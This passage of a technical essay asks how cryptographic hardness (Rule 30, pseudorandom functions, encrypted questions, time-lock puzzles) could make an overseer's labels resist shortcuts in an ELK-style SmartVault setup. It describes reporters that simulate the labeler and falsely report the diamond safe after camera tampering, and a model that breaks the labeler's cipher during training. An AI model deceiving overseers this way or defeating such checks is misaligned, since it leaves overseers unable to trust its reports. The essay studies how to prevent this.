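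The question about computation is the one closest to irreducibility, but even a "yes" would leave room for a large shortcut. Direct simulation takes about n² updates. A "yes" would not rule out a method that needed only n operations, which would be about a billion times faster at the billionth cell. Wolfram called the choice of n as the threshold somewhat arbitrary and said he didn't doubt that n² could be improved on. Proving that no fast method exists is much harder than finding one. He noted that almost all known explicit lower bounds on computations are weak, often just the time needed to read the input.

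Wolfram's evidence that Rule 30 is irreducible is that attempts to predict it have failed. He ran many statistical tests on its center column without finding a significant departure from randomness, and he failed to train a neural network to compute the column. Among the column's first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black. But a pattern can pass such tests for a while and then become simple. Wolfram describes a four-color automaton whose center column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays at one value for at least a million.

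An even balance of colors is also weak evidence that a rule is hard to predict. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if every starting cell is an independent fair coin flip, each later cell of Rule 30 is black with probability 1/2. The proof covers every rule in which changing the left neighbor always changes the result. Rule 90 is one of these rules, and it is easy to predict from its starting row.

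### What universality proves about Rule 110

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. His construction was very slow, but in 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that Rule 110 can do this efficiently, and that predicting it is P-complete. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, shows that three rules that each produce only frozen or oscillating patterns can reproduce Rule 110 exactly when repeated in a fixed order along the row, using three times the space and time.

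P is the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NC is the class a parallel computer with a reasonable number of processors can solve in time that grows like a power of the logarithm of that length. A problem is *P-complete* if it is in P and every other problem in P can be converted into it by a fast parallel computation. For Rule 110, the problem is to find the color of a given cell after t steps from a given starting row, where t counts toward the length of the input.

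If this problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too. Most theorists think some problems in P are not in NC, but they haven't proved it. If P and NC were equal, P-completeness would be no obstacle to fast parallel prediction.

Rule 90 can be predicted with a fast parallel method. At step 1,000, each cell depends on only 64 cells of the starting row, because 64 of the coefficients C(1000, k) are odd. The cell is black if an odd number of those 64 were black. With enough parallel processors, this can be computed in six rounds by combining cells in pairs. If P and NC differ, no such method can work for Rule 110 from every starting row. A smaller parallel speedup, such as from t steps to the square root of t, might still be possible. A related question, whether a neural network with a fixed number of layers can do the work of many sequential steps, comes up again with distilled evaluators.

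Also, as Wolfram points out, universality means only that some starting rows make the automaton perform a given computation. Cook had to design his rows carefully, so Rule 110 could be hard to predict from those rows but easy from most others.

### The time hierarchy theorem

The time hierarchy theorem is a result about the lack of shortcuts that needs no unproved assumption. It shows that computers can solve more problems when given enough extra time. In the version Zwirn and Delahaye cite, some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps on inputs of length n but not in n² steps. The gap can also be much larger, for example between n² and n³.

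The proof constructs a problem that every fast program gets wrong on at least one input. A machine D treats each input as the text of a program and runs that program on its own text for up to n² steps. If the program answers "yes" in that time, D answers "no". In every other case, D answers "yes". If a program M never takes more than n² steps, then D, given M's text, runs M to the end and gives the opposite answer, so M and D disagree on that input. D needs somewhat more than n² steps, because running another program and counting its steps take extra work. If M's text is too short for that extra work to fit within D's time limit, adding comments makes it long enough.

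The theorem and the efficient universality of Rule 110 together rule out a shortcut for Rule 110 as good as Rule 90's. For a fixed starting row, the work in Rule 90's shortcut grows with the number of digits in t, not with t itself. If one method were this fast for Rule 110 from every starting row, it could finish every exponentially long computation in polynomial time, which contradicts the theorem.

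For a training run, the guarantee is much too weak. D is built purely to contradict programs, and the proof shows only worst-case hardness. A small change gives an average-case version, in which D reads a program from the beginning of the input and runs it on the whole input. A program k bits long then appears at the beginning of a fraction 2^-k of all inputs, and it gets all of those wrong. For a 100-bit program, the guaranteed error is about one in 10^30. A trained network can take billions of bits to describe, so its guaranteed error would be far smaller.

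D could do better by testing many fast programs on every input of a given length, then choosing labels that make each program wrong about half the time. But 40-bit inputs would require a trillion tests per program, so producing the labels would take far too much computation.

The theorem also concerns only programs that handle inputs of every length, so it doesn't cover a predictor that takes great resources to build and works for one input size. The definition of shortcut resistance includes such predictors.

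### Predicting a blurred version

Physicists usually don't need every detail of a system. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a blurred description of an automaton could follow its own rule. They grouped cells into blocks of N, ran the automaton N steps at a time, and gave each block a label that discarded some of its detail. This works if the labels after each N steps depend only on the labels before them. In that case, blurring the starting row and running the new rule gives the same result as running the original automaton and blurring at the end.

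Rule 146, for example, belongs to the group of automata that Wolfram considered seemingly random. It makes a cell black if, one step earlier, the cell and its two neighbors were all black, only the left neighbor was, or only the right neighbor was. Checking the possible neighborhoods shows that three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So if the row is divided into blocks of three cells, a block is all black after three steps exactly when it and both neighboring blocks were all black at the start. If all-black blocks are labeled 1 and all others 0, the labels follow Rule 128, one of the simplest rules, with one update for every three steps of Rule 146.

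Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplifications of some kind for 240 of the 256 rules, but many of those rules were simple to begin with, and others turned into rules that were just as complicated, such as Rule 105, which became Rule 150. Rule 110 can be reduced to a rule in which everything turns white immediately, but only by checking whether a block reads 01010, a pattern that can appear only in the starting cells. Even for Rule 146, nine random cells are all black with probability 1/512, so always answering "not all black" would nearly always be right.

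The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain include Rule 30. They didn't know whether they failed because of something deep or only because of limited computing power. Their results show that a complicated process can have predictable summaries, but not that every such process has them, or that they are the summaries people care about.

### Reusing repeated patterns

Hashlife, which Bill Gosper published in 1984 for the Game of Life, saves computation without losing any detail. It stores the future of each distinct block of cells and reuses that result whenever the block appears again.

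In one dimension, four cells are enough to determine the middle two after one step. To advance eight cells, the method looks up three overlapping blocks of four, which gives the middle six cells after one step. It then looks up two overlapping blocks of four within those six, which gives the middle four after two steps. Sixteen cells give the middle eight after four steps. Each time the block doubles in size, a single lookup can skip twice as many steps. The method can skip enormous numbers of steps when the pattern repeats itself a lot, because few blocks are new, but it saves little when almost every large block is new.

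Storing precomputed results speeds up even Rule 30 a little. There are only 65,536 possible blocks of sixteen cells, so a computer can store the outcome for each one. Each lookup then advances eight cells by four steps, replacing at least 32 separate updates. This is another example of amortized prediction. Stored results could similarly speed up an overseer's reasoning if the same small inferences kept recurring.

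### A yes-or-no label for a matter of degree

Irreducibility is a yes-or-no property, and its definitions have to ignore constant-factor speedups. This is because a machine can be redesigned to run any constant number of times faster, apart from the time it takes to read its input, according to a theorem cited by Zwirn and Delahaye. Training penalties, however, do depend on constant factors. In the earlier SmartVault example, the translator used a thousandth of the operations that the full simulator did. A simulator that ran a thousand times faster would eliminate that advantage, even if the process it simulated were irreducible.

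Whether a system counts as irreducible also depends on how it is described. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, argues that irreducibility "is not absolute". The molecules of air in a room move chaotically, yet the air's pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. On this view, calling a system irreducible may only mean that nobody has yet found the variables that would make it predictable.

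The best reply is that irreducibility belongs to a question about a system rather than to the system. The gas law gives a gas's pressure but not the position of any molecule, and being able to predict the pressure easily doesn't make the positions easier to predict. Once the question is fixed, the earlier measure of shortcut resistance, with its budget and error, can replace the yes-or-no label. This reply succeeds, but it makes Wolfram's claim much less useful to someone designing an overseer, because knowing that an overseer's reasoning is irreducible would not be enough to determine how hard its verdicts are to predict.

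### Verdicts as coarse summaries

A verdict summarizes a long process in one word, and some summaries of Rule 30 are easy to predict. MathWorld notes that the number of black cells in row n stays very close to n. Row 1,000 has 2,001 cells, so about half of them should be black. If an overseer ran Rule 30 for n steps and gave a verdict on whether more than a third of the row was black, a reporter could answer "yes" for every large n without running anything. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for predicting whether the number of black cells is even.

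Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton that illustrates the same point. Each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128, and neither affects the other. Predicting the full state is as hard as predicting Rule 110, but predicting the digits alone is easy. The engineer whose verdicts mostly follow one pattern in the code is a similar case.

Rule 30's center column does better on the first of the four conditions, that prediction using little computation fails on the training cases. If the questions are cell positions well beyond the published billion, no known method predicts the answers with little computation, although nobody has proved that none exists. Labels at moderate depths take a manageable amount of computation, since one simulation produces every center cell up to the depth it reaches. But like the digits of π, the column fails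 the third condition, because its colors carry no information about the question asked. It also fails the fourth, because a direct translator would match these labels only by chance.

Mixing the two kinds of process doesn't obviously help. Suppose the engineer's verdict were reversed whenever a distant Rule 30 cell was black. Simulators would then have to compute the cell, but so would any other reporter that matched the labels, including one that started from the truth, so the translator would gain no advantage.

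The first and third conditions are in tension. If small, incidental changes in the reasoning often flip the verdict, a simulator has to follow every step, but the labels are unreliable. A verdict that survives such changes is more trustworthy, but a rough approximation of the reasoning is also more likely to reach it.

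## Secret-key functions and encrypted evidence

The evidence that Rule 30 has no shortcut is mostly that people have looked for one and failed. Cryptography also rests on unproved claims of hardness, but cryptographers state exactly what an attacker may do and what counts as success. They have also proved that many of their claims are equivalent, and they work with average-case hardness, the kind a training run needs.

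### Easy to compute, hard to invert

A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical inputs. An efficient program computes f, but every efficient program A satisfies

Pr[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)] < 1/p(n)

for every polynomial p once n is large enough, where x is a random string of n bits. A receives f(x) and succeeds if it finds any input with that output. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and A may use randomness. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since recovering the primes from the product seems to be hard.

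Such functions let someone make a puzzle and know its answer without having to solve it. For example, a labeler can pick x, show f(x) and ask a question about x.

The gap between the work of making a problem and the work of solving it need not be enormous. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith, 2026) studies f(M, x) = (M, Mx), where M is a random n-by-n matrix and x a random vector, with entries from a large finite field (such as the integers modulo a large prime). Computing Mx takes about n² operations. Recovering x means solving n linear equations, for which the best published method took about n^2.372 operations. If n is 10,000, and constant factors are ignored, the solver does about 30 times as much work as the labeler. An OpenAI result has since lowered the exponent to 9/4, which reduces the ratio to 10, and a later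 preprint extended that result to every field. Such a margin is too small for the security a bank needs, but a penalty on computation time could still be sensitive to it.

Couteau and colleagues also limit how many easy cases there can be. A program that solves 1% of random systems can be used to solve almost any other system. Multiplying both sides of a system by a matrix I + uvᵀ, where u and v are random vectors, leaves the solution unchanged and takes only about n² operations. Repeating this step produces a random walk among matrices, which for almost every starting matrix soon reaches one the program can handle. The total time is roughly a hundred times that of the original program. If almost all systems are too hard to solve in that time, no reporter can find a convenient 1% to solve quickly.

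### Functions that look random without the key

A *pseudorandom function* is a keyed function F_k whose outputs no efficient test can tell from random ones without the key. Let D be a program that may ask a black box for its output on any inputs it likes and then answers 0 or 1. The box contains either F_k, with a random n-bit key k, or a function R chosen at random from all functions with the same input and output lengths. F is pseudorandom if every efficient D satisfies

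|Pr[D answers 1 given F_k] − Pr[D answers 1 given R]| < 1/p(n)

for every polynomial p and all large enough n.

Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build one in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986). They started from a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches n random bits into 2n bits that look random. Call the left half of the output G₀ and the right half G₁. To compute F_k on the input 101, start with the key, take the right half, apply G to that and take the left half, then apply G again and take the right half:

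F_k(101) = G₁(G₀(G₁(k))).

Each input specifies a path down a binary tree with the key at its root. With 128-bit inputs, the tree has about 3 × 10^38 endpoints, but reaching any one takes only 128 applications of G. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby later built such a generator from any one-way function. A pseudorandom function also yields a one-way function, so pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do.

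### Why examples don't help

Suppose a training method sees many pairs (x, F_k(x)), where F_k(x) is a single bit, and then correctly predicts the bit for a new x with probability 1/2 + ε. This method can be used to test whether a box holds F_k or a random function. The test gets training examples from the box, trains the predictor on them, and compares its guess for a fresh input with the box's output. The guess is right with probability 1/2 + ε if the box holds F_k, but exactly 1/2 if it holds a random function, because the fresh bit is then independent of everything seen so far. The test therefore has advantage ε, which must be negligible if F_k is pseudorandom.

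This argument applies to predictors with any network architecture, trained by any polynomial-time algorithm, even if the learner chooses its own examples. It also covers the computation used in training, which is otherwise hard to account for when prediction is amortized. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10^38 attempts. A training run of 10^28 operations would get through about one key in thirty billion, even on the unrealistic assumption that each key takes only one operation to test.

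Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant extended this to much simpler functions in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989). They used public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. A learner can therefore make its own training set by choosing bits, encrypting them and recording the pairs. If training on those pairs produced a program that recovered new bits noticeably better than chance, the learner would have broken the encryption without the secret key. Kearns and Valiant showed that fairly small logical formulas, and networks of yes-or-no threshold units with a fixed number of layers, can decrypt if the inputs are suitably prepared. Learning those classes from examples is therefore at least as hard as breaking the encryption systems they used, which rely on the difficulty of problems such as factoring.

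By the earlier definition of shortcut resistance, a function with one fixed key has a shortcut, because the program for F with the key written into it is a small predictor for F_k. The cryptographic argument shows only that this shortcut is hard to find, which is enough for training as long as nobody leaks the key. Using a fresh key for each question removes the problem, because a stored key doesn't help with the next question.

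### The assumption behind all of this

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, settling the most famous open problem in computer science, because if P equaled NP, anyone could invert f one bit at a time. Given y = f(x), an attacker would first ask whether some input that begins with 0 produces y. This is an NP question, because a computer can quickly check a proposed input. If the answer is yes, the attacker would keep the 0 and ask about inputs that begin with 00. If it is no, the attacker would write 1 and ask about inputs that begin with 10. For a 128-bit input, 128 questions are enough to find an input that produces y.

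The reverse may not hold. P could differ from NP because rare inputs are hard, even if typical ones are easy. Impagliazzo described an even less convenient possibility, which he named Pessiland, where many NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. People there would often meet hard problems but could not produce hard problems along with their answers. That would be a problem for this approach to overseeing an AI system, because the labeler has to produce both.

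### Adding a secret bit to each verdict

The most direct use of a pseudorandom function is to scramble the verdicts. Let v(x) be the engineer's verdict on program x, with 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", and publish the label

ℓ(x) = v(x) ⊕ F_k(x),

where ⊕ leaves the verdict alone if the secret bit is 0 and reverses it if the bit is 1. A reporter that simulates the engineer perfectly now matches half the labels. If any efficient reporter did better, someone could combine its guesses with the engineer's verdicts to predict F_k.

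The direct translator also matches half the labels, so they provide no training signal, just as with the engineer who flips coins. Handing out the key doesn't favor the translator either, for the same reason that reversing verdicts with a Rule 30 cell didn't. The construction meets the condition that prediction with little compute must fail, but it does so by making the labels useless for training.

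Scrambling only some of the labels fails more quietly. Suppose the secret function reverses a fraction δ of the verdicts. A reporter that disagrees with the engineer's real verdicts at rate a will disagree with the published labels at rate

a(1 − δ) + (1 − a)δ = δ + a(1 − 2δ).

In the SmartVault example, the full simulator, the translator and the cheap simulator disagreed with 0%, 0.1% and 1% of the labels. With δ at 10%, those rates become 10%, 10.08% and 10.8%. The order stays the same, but the gaps shrink by a fifth. Both ends of the range of λ in which training favors the translator also fall by a fifth, so multiplying λ by 0.8 exactly restores the original comparison among the three.

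### Asking about an encrypted message

A better construction hides the evidence and leaves the verdict alone. The labeler writes a message m, encrypts it, shows only the ciphertext and asks a question about the message. A pseudorandom function gives a simple way to do this. Pick a random string r and publish r together with

c = m ⊕ F_k(r).

If the message is 1011 and F_k(r) is 0110, then the ciphertext c is their XOR, 1101. Anyone with the key can recompute 0110 and recover 1011, but to everyone else c looks like random bits. The labels are accurate and take almost no work to produce, since the labeler wrote the message, yet for a predictor without the key, inferring the answer from the ciphertext is as hard as breaking the encryption.

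When only the labeler knows the message, the translator has nothing to translate, as in the encrypted case that Christiano and colleagues mentioned. If 70% of such messages mention a robber, the translator and the simulator will both output 70% and get the same loss.

The translator gains an advantage only if the predictor has recovered the message. The developers might try to force this by making later observations depend on the message. For instance, a machine with the key could decrypt it and open a door if the message is "open". But the developers also have to give the predictor a way to recover the message, perhaps the key or a sensor that recorded the labeler typing. Otherwise, the predictor can only forecast whether the door will open from the probability that the message is "open".

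The door has another flaw. A human simulator takes the predicted video as input, so if the video shows the door opening, the simulator can work out what the message said. The later observation has to depend on the message without revealing it, which a one-way function f makes possible. Suppose a screen in the vault displays f(m) a minute later. A predictor with the key can decrypt m and forecast the screen. A person who sees both the ciphertext and f(m) still can't recover a long random message, so neither can a simulator that starts from what that person sees. The translator can answer correctly by looking up m in the predictor's state, and accurate labels are easy to obtain.

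However, a reporter that reads the predictor's state isn't limited to the visible evidence. It could find m in that state and then work out what a person who had written m would answer. This reporter simulates the labeler, but the hard part of its work is translating the predictor's state.

| Reporter | Only the labeler knows the message | The predictor has recovered the message |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Guesses | Answers correctly |
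| Simulator given only what a person sees | Guesses | Guesses |
| Simulator that also reads the predictor's state | Guesses | Answers correctly |

Christiano and colleagues might count the bottom row as partial progress, since they would have accepted a reporter with direct translation somewhere inside it. But the reporter could still fail on ordinary questions by following the rule "find out what the labeler knew, then answer as the labeler would." This rule fits every label, because the labeler knew the message when labeling encrypted questions and knew only what the camera showed when labeling questions about the diamond. When somebody tampers with the camera, a reporter following the rule answers that the diamond is safe.

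The SmartVault numbers make the problem concrete. Suppose a tenth of the training questions are encrypted yes-or-no questions with even odds, and the translator gets them all right. A cheap simulator that can only guess at those now disagrees with 5.9% of all labels, up from 1%. The largest λ at which the translator still wins rises from about 9 × 10^-9 to 6 × 10^-8, which looks like a real gain. Now let the cheap simulator translate on encrypted questions, at a million operations each, and simulate on the rest. It disagrees with 0.9% of labels and averages 109,000 operations. The translator disagrees with 0.09% and uses a million. The limit is

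(0.009 − 0.0009) / (1,000,000 − 109,000) ≈ 9 × 10^-9,

exactly where it started. The two reporters do the same thing on encrypted questions, so those questions can't affect which one wins.

Encrypted questions could still help if learning to read messages from the predictor's state made it easier to learn to read the diamond's location. Cryptography can't establish whether it would, because that depends on how networks generalize.

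The developers could also use deliberately weak encryption. With a 30-bit key, a search program attached to the predictor could try all of the roughly one billion keys and recover the message without being given the key. A simulator would have to repeat the search. The developers would need a fresh key for each message, because a reporter could otherwise store the key. They would also need to vary the random string r. If r never changed and every message began with the same words, somebody could encrypt those words once under every key, save the results in a few gigabytes, and then look up each key. None of this stops the mixed reporter, which reads the message in the same place the translator does.

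### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The constructions depend on unproved assumptions, some of which were undermined in 2026. The best known of these concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins up to three variables or their negations with "or". Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which is that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) time. Under the strong version, the best possible time approaches 2^n as the clauses get longer.

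Both are false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that handles clauses of any fixed length in time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

apart from a factor polynomial in the size of the formula, and came with a machine-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound. Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, also machine-checked. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments as well as deciding whether there are any.

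The saving grows very slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would fall to n/2 only when n reached 2^256, or about 10^77 variables. The real algorithm is slower still. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's settings that the algorithm searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough to benefit. Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm would beat the solvers people already use.

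### Which average-case results lost support

Theorists had used the strong hypothesis to argue that certain problems are hard on average by precise amounts, which would be very useful for setting a computation budget. Marshall Ball, Alon Rosen, Manuel Sabin and Prashant Nalini Vasudevan gave leading examples in *Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness* (2017). One starts from the orthogonal vectors problem, the task of deciding whether two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones contain a pair, one from each list, that never has a 1 in the same position. Checking every pair takes about n² steps, and the strong hypothesis implied that no method could do much better, even for fairly short vectors.

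Ball and colleagues wrote the number of such pairs as a polynomial, which can also be evaluated on random numbers modulo a large prime. They then showed how to find its value at any chosen point from its values at random points. For example, to find xy at (3, 4) modulo 101, one can pick a random direction, say (5, 2), and evaluate xy at one, two and three steps along it. The points are (8, 6), (13, 8) and (18, 10), and the values are 48, 3 and 79. For a polynomial of degree two, the value at the start of the line is three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third. That gives 214, which is 12 modulo 101, the same as 3 × 4. Each of the three points, taken alone, is uniformly random, so a program that is right on nearly all random inputs can be used to get the answer at any input. Therefore, if some inputs need n² time, typical ones need nearly as much.

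The trick still works, but the bound it was meant to spread has lost its main support. The refutation doesn't supply a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors, and Fortnow points out that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. Some support survives for longer vectors. Suppose we split a formula's variables into two halves and make a vector for each assignment to each half, with a 1 for every clause that assignment leaves unsatisfied. A vector from one half is orthogonal to a vector from the other exactly when their assignments together satisfy the formula. A much faster method for orthogonal vectors would therefore give a faster method for formulas whose clauses have no length limit. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), the conjecture that no such method exists is still open.

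Ball and colleagues also started from two other conjectures, both now false as originally stated. They concern 3SUM, which asks whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the problem of finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Bill Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that Anthropic lowered the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest paths with whole-number distances. For a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM bound is 1.6% below the old one. Gasarch suggests conjecturing n^1.5 and n^2.5 instead, at least until AI finds something faster.

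Savings this small would hardly change a training penalty, but they weaken the kind of evidence people had for these conjectures. In notes written two years earlier, Gasarch cited many failed attempts to disprove them as a reason to believe them, and regretted that nothing stronger was available. He had a better reason to believe P ≠ NP, since a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP. That argument still stands, though he said it also fell short of a proof.

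### Why one-way functions survive

The new running time is very far from polynomial. Brunner and colleagues note that its exponent grows faster than n to any fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99. It is therefore consistent with Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt's 1990 conjecture that no algorithm solves satisfiability in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) on inputs of length L for any ε > 0. Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds survive under this older conjecture with slightly smaller exponents. They also list weaker conjectures to use if it fails too. The list ends with the possibility, still open, that P = NP, in which case theorists could study which polynomial is the right one.

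To invert a one-way function with the new algorithm, the problem must first be translated into 3-SAT, which adds variables. Suppose a cipher with a 128-bit key takes 30,000 logic gates to compute, so that the formula has about 30,000 variables, one for each gate. The algorithm would have to cut the exponent by a factor of more than 200 just to match trying every key. Fortnow makes the same point about the traveling salesman problem, where the translation adds so many variables that the new algorithm gains nothing.

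A function cannot be exponentially hard to invert if a standard theoretical machine computes it in time proportional to the input length n. This follows from a consequence that Fortnow mentions and Bernardo Subercaseaux observed. If guessing an answer and checking it take time T on such a machine, an ordinary algorithm can do the same job in 2^(o(T)) time. For a function f of this kind, guessing x and checking that f(x) = y takes time proportional to n, so an ordinary algorithm can invert f in 2^(o(n)) time. The function could still be hard enough for the standard definition, which requires only that every polynomial-time attack fail, and functions that take longer to compute could still be exponentially hard to invert.

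### Attacks on particular systems

Cryptographers also rely on specific problems being hard, and several of those assumptions have weakened. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a public key is a point Q = kP on a curve, where P is a known point and k is secret. Computing Q takes a few hundred steps for a 256-bit k. Recovering k from Q is the discrete logarithm problem, and the usual methods need about 2^128 steps. According to kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, researchers in Bochum, including Akshima and Eike Kiltz, posted a subexponential algorithm for this problem in late October 2026. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm as building on the 3-SAT results and cites such discoveries as a reason to design proof systems that use no cryptography. A deterministic algorithm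 followed on November 24, according to 菅野's *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*.

"Subexponential" describes growth as keys get longer, so neither result by itself makes a 256-bit key breakable. Separately, the US National Security Agency announced in early December that recent discoveries weaken some deployed cryptography. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, says the affected systems use elliptic curves and that RSA, which depends on factoring, is not affected. The details are unpublished, and Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, was still working from rumors on December 5.

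Anthropic has published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was meant to resist quantum computers and was under consideration as a US standard. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that a Claude model working with one researcher found the attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the number of bits of security, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). If breaking the scheme had taken 2^128 steps, it would now take about 2^64. The attack doesn't work on Falcon, a related scheme that relies on a different problem.

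Lattice cryptography often relies on *learning with errors* (LWE), in which an attacker sees many linear equations in a secret vector, each with a little random noise added to its right-hand side. Without the noise, these would be the easily solved systems that Couteau and colleagues study. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, proves that LWE can be solved in time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) for certain ranges of noise and modulus. The divisor ln ln n grows slowly, from 1.9 when n is a thousand to 2.6 when n is a million. Hu's analysis doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM, the US standard for exchanging keys, whose equations have extra algebraic structure.

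On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems, and the fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, roughly 2^((log n)^c) for some constant c. An expert panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or the signature standard ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organizations to continue moving to quantum-resistant systems.

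All of these attacks are on public-key systems. A labeler who encrypts messages for a training run can use secret-key encryption, which requires only a pseudorandom function, and can double the key length with little extra computation. The encryption also has to resist the reporter only until training ends, because an attack published afterward can't change what the reporter has already learned. The main concern is therefore an attack that the system finds during training. Gradient descent is unlikely to find a new attack against a well-studied cipher, but the HAWK result came from a language model that had 60 hours to reason and run experiments. If a system like that were attached to the predictor and broke the labeler's cipher once, the reporter could reuse the attack on every later question.

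## Time-lock puzzles and other functions that force sequential work

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, designed a puzzle for sending messages to the future, such as an auction bid that nobody can open until the bidding ends. This requires *sequential hardness*, meaning that a task takes many steps one after another and parallel machines don't help. Encrypting the message with a weak key would also force a predictor to search for it, but they pointed out two problems that their puzzle avoids: a thousand machines can search a thousand times faster than one, and a lucky guess can end the search at any moment.

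### Squaring in order

The puzzle's maker multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product N, a starting number a and a count T. The solver squares a and takes the remainder after dividing by N, then does the same to each result, for T squarings in total. This gives a^(2^T) modulo N. The maker has added this number to the key of an ordinary cipher, so a solver who finishes can subtract it to recover the key and decrypt the message.

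With p = 11 and q = 23, N is 253. Starting from 2, ten squarings give

4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71.

The third number is 3 because 16² is 256, which is 3 more than 253. Without p and q, the only known way to find the tenth number is to find the ninth first.

Someone who knows p and q can compute (p − 1)(q − 1) = 220. By Euler's theorem, 2^220 leaves a remainder of 1 modulo 253, so they can drop multiples of 220 from the exponent. Ten squarings turn 2 into 2^1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 144 when divided by 220. The answer is therefore 2^144 modulo 253. Since 2^144 = 2^128 × 2^16, and these factors leave remainders of 36 and 9, the product is 36 × 9 = 324, which reduces to 71.

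The saving is small for ten squarings but grows quickly. For a thousand squarings, the exponent reduces to 56, and the maker can reach the answer, 163, in about twenty multiplications. For 80 trillion squarings with a 2,048-bit N, the maker needs roughly 3,000 multiplications. The primes are a *trapdoor*, secret information that makes a hard computation easy for whoever holds it.

This closely fits the first two conditions for a protected overseer. The trapdoor holder can compute labels with almost no work, everyone else has to do T squarings, and the developers can set T to any number. The guarantee assumes that nobody can factor N and that nobody without the factors has a faster method. On the second assumption, Rivest and colleagues said only that they knew of no obvious way to spread the work over many machines, apart from a small amount of parallelism within each squaring. Cryptographers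 have since proved that finding any speedup is as hard as factoring N, but only for a restricted class of algebraic programs.

A computation-time penalty that counts total operations is the same for a billion squarings whether they run in sequence or in parallel. Having to run them in sequence matters only if something limits the number of consecutive steps, such as a network's fixed number of layers.

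### The puzzle that MIT set for 35 years

In 1999, Rivest made a puzzle called LCS35 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Solving it required about 80 trillion squarings, a number he chose to keep a time capsule closed for 35 years. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. He used a single processor core, according to *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*. A rival group called Cryptophage started much later, used a programmable chip configured for fast squaring, and needed about two months.

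Those times work out to about 700,000 squarings per second for Fabrot and 15 million for Cryptophage. Neither found a way to avoid doing the squarings. Rivest told My TechDecisions that the challenge of doing 80 trillion of them "remains unbroken", but that hardware and software had made each one take far fewer resources than he predicted. He also set a replacement puzzle, which is expected to last at least 15 years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

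LCS35 was solved sooner than expected, but solving it still took the intended number of sequential steps. A penalty on a reporter's operations depends on that number. A deadline in days would be much less reliable, because it depends on the fastest chip anyone builds.

### Delay functions that anyone can check

Only the maker of a time-lock puzzle can check its answer quickly. In 2018, Dan Boneh, Joseph Bonneau, Benedikt Bünz and Ben Fisch defined the *verifiable delay function*, whose output anyone can check quickly. A setup procedure fixes public parameters for a chosen delay T. An evaluation procedure turns each input into an output and a proof, using about T consecutive steps, and parallel machines can't speed this up much. A verification procedure then uses the proof to check the output, and only one output per input will pass.

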